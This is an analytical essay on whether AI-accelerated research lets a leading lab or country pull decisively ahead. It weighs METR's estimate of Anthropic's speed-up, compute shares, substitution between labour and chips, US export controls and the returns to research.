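If capability is what matters, a follower can fall seriously behind even if its lag in time doesn't grow. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides by a multiplier that rises along the way. It estimates that humans alone would take about three and a half years to get from an AI that matches the best human coders to one that matches the best human AI researchers. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, that stretch would take about four months. A follower six months behind would not have started it when the leader finished.

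Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson argued about this in the LessWrong comments on Davidson's Forethought essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Davidson estimated that in an explosion as fast as AI 2027's, a six-month lead would amount to about a millionfold difference in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. That implies effective compute doubling about every nine days. He guessed that the lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Kokotajlo said that if everything moves 100 times faster than normal, being six months ahead is like fielding an army from 50 years in the future.

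The comparison with an army needs more than a lead in software. Davidson pointed out that the follower would have about equally good AI once the software explosion ended. If factories and robots then took many years to transform the economy, the follower would have time to catch up. According to the scenario's explanation of its multiplier, a multiplier of 100 might halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every three or four days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress hit its limits. That would take 18 to 37 days. A leader six months ahead could then train such models 32 to 1,000 times more cheaply than its rival, but it would have that full advantage for only about five months before the rival began the same burst.

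In that case both measures matter, because the capability lead determines how much the leader can do and the clock-time lead determines how long it has to do it. Kokotajlo expected the industrial explosion to overlap with the software one. He thought the leader would have more than half of the world's economy, weighted by its usefulness for further growth, by the time the follower had nearly matched its AI. Davidson agreed that this would be enough, but doubted that the leader could reach it that soon. He thought the leader would probably need robots and factories that doubled in number in less than three months, within a few months of the software explosion's end. The think tank RAND's model of competing blocs also tracks how advanced each bloc's technology is separately from how widely it has deployed AI and how much hardware and capital it has.

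A rival with much more computing power can overcome even a large lead in software. Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead but with only 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He started to argue that Israel could outgrow everyone else, then conceded that the United States would probably catch up fairly quickly. He went on to consider a version in which the United States still needed six more months to build superintelligence.

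Kokotajlo gave a chance of at least 5% but less than 50% that superintelligent AI would develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months, which would fit inside a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner, who argued that the lead would be decisive, wrote in Situational Awareness that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If it takes that long, a follower six months behind would have its own superintelligence well before then.

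## How much does AI already speed up the labs that lead?

A developer's head start grows only if it gets a speed-up that its followers get later or not at all. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, a leading developer, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. But most of the evidence for this is secret, and other leading companies use AI in much the same way.

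### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

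The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer show differences between them, so no single benchmark covers several years of progress. The index therefore combines many models' scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model that does well on hard benchmarks ranks high even if nobody ran it on the easy ones.

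METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The comparison assumes that a point on the index means about as much at the top of the scale as lower down.

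The estimate depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding more internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz finds the acceleration convincing but grants that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. A single jump would add to Anthropic's lead only once, whereas a faster pace would keep adding to it.

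When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the lower number may understate its progress. The 1.4 is therefore a poor guide to how much faster other developers are progressing.

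METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace to 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would bring it to about 1.7 times.

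The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, was surprised to reach the same estimate of 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. In response, the group moved its forecasts earlier and now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. That is a big change to base mainly on one assessment, especially one that outsiders cannot check.

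### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

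Anthropic's redactions remove some of the most important points, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but that analysis is redacted too, so readers cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered or how close any came to being decisive.

METR's conclusion still deserves some weight, because its staff saw more than the public did and were allowed to say where their findings depended on evidence the public couldn't see. But METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it.

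Anthropic's explanation for the redactions suggests that the details of how it got faster would help its competitors. If so, some of the speed-up comes from know-how they do not yet have.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

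The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave the public the more modest account, even though a company preparing to sell shares might want to exaggerate how much its AI helps it.

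### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, points out that progress comes partly from training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

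In a simple model, algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers and computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up of labor, with a lot of uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

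The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey on AI use showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI is far better now, but self-reports could still be very inaccurate.

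Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test also has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

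Tripling software progress takes about seven times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, but three times as much if research compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

This is a serious objection, but Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR had seen internal data on compute. If Tadepalli is right, more of Anthropic's speed-up comes from an ordinary advantage in resources, which a competitor could match by buying chips.

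### Eight times the code

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

Eight times as much code can produce much less than eight times as much progress. Suppose writing code is half of a researcher's work, and output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and everything else the researcher does, such as thinking and interpreting results. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises to √8, or about 2.8, times its original level.

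In Greenblatt's equation, 2.8 times as much research labor, with research compute held fixed, makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of overall progress, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The right-hand column repeats the calculation assuming that half the new code is worthless.

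| | All the code is useful | Half of it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per engineer | 8 times | 4 times |
| Research output per person | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |

Some of the new code is surely worth less than the old. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and engineers use it for jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but hardly anyone would have spent four years on them, so they did not save Anthropic four years of planned work.

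The calculated figure could also be too low, because it assumes AI helps only with code. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The code figures are from the spring, and METR's assessment ended in late October, so a pace of 1.4 or 1.5 in the earlier period could be consistent with 1.7 in the later one.

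### Can AI do the research itself?

The speed-up could grow much larger if AI took over the parts of research that people still do. Claude already does very well at reaching a fixed target. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to make a small AI's training code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster.

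Anthropic also gave Claude an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods are scored by how much they close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

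Both of these tasks had a clear measure of success. AI has done worse in outside tests that require more judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that AI falls short on such open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. The METR post behind that news story still emphasized progress in its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

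Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. The company found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these results don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers overall, but the improvement between models is still informative.

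These failures are consistent with METR's estimate of the overall pace, because an AI that cannot choose a good research question can still save a lot of time for someone who can. But they suggest that people will remain a limit on the speed-up until AI gets better at judgment.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, accepts that AI helps to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, each round of improvement produces far less than one further round, so the process dies down unless people keep adding chips and researchers. Naam also argued that even maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources,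 that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down, and that the data showed no sign of runaway acceleration.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, answers part of this. Progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated, and training compute does not explain the acceleration. If better AI were only making up for harder problems, the pace would have stayed the same.

But METR did not show that the loop can sustain itself. Cotra's arithmetic supports Naam in one respect, since a tenfold speed-up of labor only doubles progress. Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion, because better models will speed up researchers further, which will produce better models sooner. Both views are consistent with a pace that has doubled once. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating over the coming year even if chips don't arrive any faster, whereas on Naam's view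 it should level off.

Naam returned to the subject in November, after METR's report. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave lengths 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those Google observed. The AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both companies.

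These gaps are a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend benchmark trends to fully automated research. They matter less for METR's estimate of the present speed-up, which covers only progress on well-specified tasks. Still, Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on a benchmark index while their usefulness in messy, real research improves more slowly, and the next round of improvement would depend on that usefulness.

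### One lab or all of them?

OpenAI describes changes much like Anthropic's. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's measurements, its AI agents do about three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do.

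As with Anthropic's code, three days of machine work do not mean three extra days of progress. OpenAI expects its overall pace to rise by less than such figures suggest. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the supply of chips had also grown substantially, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI.

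Some of the acceleration is common to the field. Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including its own index. It traced this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several developers now build such models, so the gain was not limited to the developer that had the idea first.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's figures describe how its researchers work more than how fast its models improve, so Anthropic may have pulled ahead of OpenAI and Google in how much AI speeds up its research. But all three use their own strong models for research, and most likely the leading labs share most of the speed-up. The gap is wider between those labs and developers whose best models are weaker, though how much wider depends on which models the weaker developers can rent or download.

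Even if only the leader had a speed-up of this size, its lead would grow slowly. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a follower and AI makes its progress 1.7 times as fast. If the follower gets the same speed-up at the same time, the lead shrinks to about three and a half months. If the follower gets it a year later, the lead settles at about eight and a half months. For the lead to reach 12 months, the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the follower would have to get the speed-up more than 20 months after the leader, unless the speed-up kept growing in the meantime.

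## Does computing power limit how far a leader can pull ahead?

Computing power limits a leading company more than a leading country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so its rivals together could run far more AI than it could. But the United States has several times as much compute as China, which helps it stay ahead.

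A leader could run short of chips even without rivals, because automated researchers (copies of an AI that does research) need compute for their experiments.

### More researchers on the same chips

A fixed stock of chips holds back automated researchers more if their ideas need more testing. Adding researchers achieves little if every promising idea needs a large test run, but research could still go enormously faster if careful thought and small tests can settle most questions.

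Economists would ask whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements. With substitutes, enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. With complements, the scarcer one holds everything back, as a shortage of ovens would in a bakery with plenty of bakers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

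research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is research labor, human or automated, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the same form as the Greenblatt equation that Tadepalli used to question METR's estimate.

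For example, if labor and compute have equal weight and each starts at one unit, research effort also starts at 1. Multiplying labor by 100 while holding compute fixed raises effort to (½ + ½ × √100)², or about 30, if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, effort rises only to 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 1.98.

| Increase in research labor | Effort if σ = 2 (substitutes) | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 (complements) |
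|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1 million times | 250,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

In the last column, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort, which limits how far a leader can pull ahead by running more of them. Suppose a leader and a follower have the same number of chips, but the leader's better software lets it run 100 times as many automated researchers. The leader works about 30 times as fast if labor and compute are good substitutes, and less than twice as fast if they are complements.

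The value of σ also affects whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu's conditions imply that if σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, have to be above 1 for this to happen. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above about 1.8, using Greenblatt's weights. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find even with no extra researchers. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

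### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, labs should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. The labs did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

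The second version of the calculation gives the opposite answer. It counts the experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of its largest models, instead of raw compute. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, yet labs kept paying for them, which suggests that experiments were indispensable. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is most naturally read as zero because the model does not allow negative values. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

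Neither estimate is strong. Each uses only 27 observations, one per company per year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements. The second assumes that labs always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a figure that comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a lab had the compute to run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) suggests a very different split for the same year, in which OpenAI used more of its development compute for research and experiments than for final training runs.

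The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. A lab that manages well with somewhat fewer chips per researcher might not manage with a thousandth as many. So even if the first estimate is right about the past, it is weak evidence about a million automated researchers.

### Getting more out of each chip

A leader short of chips could run smaller experiments. If a test using a thousandth of the compute of a full training run reliably predicts the full run's result, the chips needed for one full run could instead run 1,000 tests. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain like this does not affect whether progress explodes. Automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from ever smaller tests to change that.

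Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better. If nine out of ten experiments at a lab produce nothing useful, an AI that could pick the useful one in advance would help as much as having ten times as many chips. This gain has a limit too, because at best every experiment succeeds. It also depends on research judgment, where AI has been weakest.

Better algorithms also let developers do the same work with less compute. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small model's training code, for example, would allow 52 times as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. But developers usually use such gains to build smarter models, and testing ideas at the scale of a smarter model takes more effective compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain helps experiments and training runs equally, so a lab can run no more experiments at the scale of its best model than before.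 A developer could avoid this by holding its best model at the same level for a while and using all the gains for experiments, but it would then look less far ahead in the short run.

### A tenth of the world's chips

A leader's rivals also have chips. Epoch AI measures compute in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Its main estimate of the world's working supply at the end of 2025 is about 16 million H100 equivalents. The last column of this table compares its estimates for five leading developers with that total.

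| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

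The world total is uncertain. If it was 12 million, which Epoch AI also considers possible, each share would be a third larger. But not all of this compute goes to research. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and would lose revenue if it moved those chips to research.

A leader with 10% of the world's chips would need much better software to match the research effort of all its rivals combined. Suppose that its software can run A times as many automated researchers per chip as theirs can, and that the rivals share all their results. If σ is 1 and compute and labor have equal weight, research effort is the square root of their product. The rivals have nine times as many chips, and better software multiplies the leader's labor but not its chips, so A has to be 9², or 81.

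| Leader's share of compute | A needed if σ = 2 | A needed if σ = 1 | A needed if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 81 | No value is enough |
| 25% | 6 | 9 | No value is enough |
| 40% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3 |

Amodei guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead makes A equal to 2, which is far too little for a company with a tenth of the world's chips to outpace everyone else combined. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lead would make A equal to 64. That would be enough if labor and compute were good substitutes, but not in the other two cases.

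The hurdle is lower in practice, because competing companies do not share all their results and often repeat one another's experiments. Against a single rival with the same number of chips, any advantage in software puts the leader ahead. A smarter model may also make discoveries that no number of copies of a weaker one could. Still, the table suggests that one company is unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world soon through better software alone.

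### Buying, withholding and pooling chips

A leader can increase its share of the world's compute by buying more, and investors are more willing to fund this when the leader's models are the best. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025. As a rough illustration, if two companies started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the world's total supply.

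AI developers can get more computing power by renting it from competitors. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic also rents chips from Google, whose DeepMind lab competes with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, which could become a weakness. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also calculates that five large American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Any of them might stop renting to a developer that seemed about to leave it behind, although long contracts would make this harder. A lead in software would then be worth most to a company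 that owned its chips, which currently favors Google.

Governments could increase a leader's advantage much more. If the United States merged the five developers in the table, the new project would have had about 38% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. With software only two to four times as efficient as everyone else's, it could have matched everyone else combined. The merger could also stop the five labs from repeating one another's work. Part of the gain would be lost because some research tasks have to wait for others, so research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

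China could pool its chips as well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, so a single Chinese project using every chip in the country would have had only slightly more compute than OpenAI alone. One objection in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to relying on America's larger total is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not.

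This objection is serious because national totals make the American advantage look larger than it would be in a contest between single projects. But pooling all of China's chips in one project would take them away from every other user, including the companies that now serve customers. Many of the chips are also less powerful and sit in separate data centers, which makes them harder to use for one large training run. And if OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, China would have to expand its own almost as fast to keep level.

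### The United States against China

何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022. It acquired 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because more of its chips are slower models. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one and considers it more important than a research lead of a few months.

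Estimates of China's compute differ mainly in what they include. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate of 2.7 million H100 equivalents that includes Western cloud services. A second estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI services seem to need, came to 2.8 million, though it involved a lot of guesswork.

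More chips speed up research whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements, because chips run both the automated researchers and the experiments. With equally good software, a leading country with eight times the follower's chips could put in eight times the research effort. If each doubling of effort makes progress only about 40% faster, the leader would move 2.8 times as fast. If its labs worked together and the follower copied nothing, its lead would grow in a year by almost 22 months of progress at the follower's pace.

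China is unlikely to make enough chips itself to close the gap in the next year. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall without Huawei making less, because Nvidia's output is growing quickly. China also struggles to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

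Anthropic also cites a study that found the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its controls. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls, so its choice of studies deserves some caution, though the figure is not far from Parrack's nine to one. China is less far behind in money than in chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI buildout at 15% to 20% of American investment.

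### Closing the overseas route

Until recently, Chinese developers could legally use advanced American chips by renting them abroad, because export law covered the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet. According to reporting that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way in Southeast Asia. Some chips may also have reached Chinese developers illegally. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an American official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, an accusation that Nvidia's chief executive disputed.

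A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets Chinese companies' rental of computing power. The export control agency, BIS (2026), wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use their advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in American export rules. That equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model.

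The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The effect will depend on how many licenses the government grants and how well it can detect customers who hide their ownership.

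Moonshot apparently expects the rule to slow it down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already delayed its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

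If Moonshot's models improved by the same amount with each release, doubling the time between releases would halve its rate of progress. A developer six months behind would then need 12 months to reach the leader's current level. After a year at half speed, it would need 24 months to reach the level the leader had attained by then. Anthropic hopes the United States can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Moonshot would lose less ground if it used the extra time to make each release a bigger improvement.

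Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a reason to use their chips more efficiently. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design. Z.AI says it matches models about three or four times its size. If that is right, the design will partly make up for the shortage of chips, at least until American developers adopt it and run it on many more chips.

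## Would diminishing returns let followers catch up?

Diminishing returns would let a follower catch up in capability if each improvement to AI software made the next one much harder to find. An AI that does its own research might improve fast enough to offset that difficulty for a while, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it would. Even explosive self-improvement must eventually reach a limit, where a follower on the same path would catch up, though the leader may already have used its advantage by then.

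### What r measures

The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is the total so far, so 200 researchers add twice as much to it in a year as 100 equally good ones. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple before efficiency doubles once. With S for software efficiency and R for cumulative effort, in suitable units:

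S = R^r

When people do the research, followers tend to gain ground. Suppose a leader has put in 100 units of effort and a follower 50, and each adds 10 a year. After a year the totals are 110 and 60, so the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.83. If both keep equally large staffs, the efficiency ratio between them also shrinks, whatever the value of r.

AI changes this because better software does more research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to S. Dividing by the total so far gives the rate at which R grows:

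growth rate of R ∝ S / R = R^(r − 1)

In percentage terms, S grows r times as fast as R, so it speeds up or slows down along with it.

| Returns to research | Growth as software improves | Leader's ratio to a follower with the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| r above 1 | Accelerates | Grows |
| r equal to 1 | Steady exponential | Stays the same |
| r below 1 | Slows | Shrinks |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third 18, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second requires only three papers, the two AIs finish it in 1.5 months, and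 the doublings keep getting faster if the work continues to grow by half each time. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling requires more than twice as much work as the last, because the workforce has only doubled. Tripling the work each time corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and increasing it by half corresponds to about 1.7.

Software progress that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. If a follower begins the same process six months after the leader, the leader's software is about 14 times as efficient as the follower's at that point. The ratio falls to 3.3 six months later and to 1.8 a year after that, although the follower is still six months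 behind. If r were exactly 1, the ratio would stay at about 64.

### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, and Epoch AI produced most of them.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
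| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

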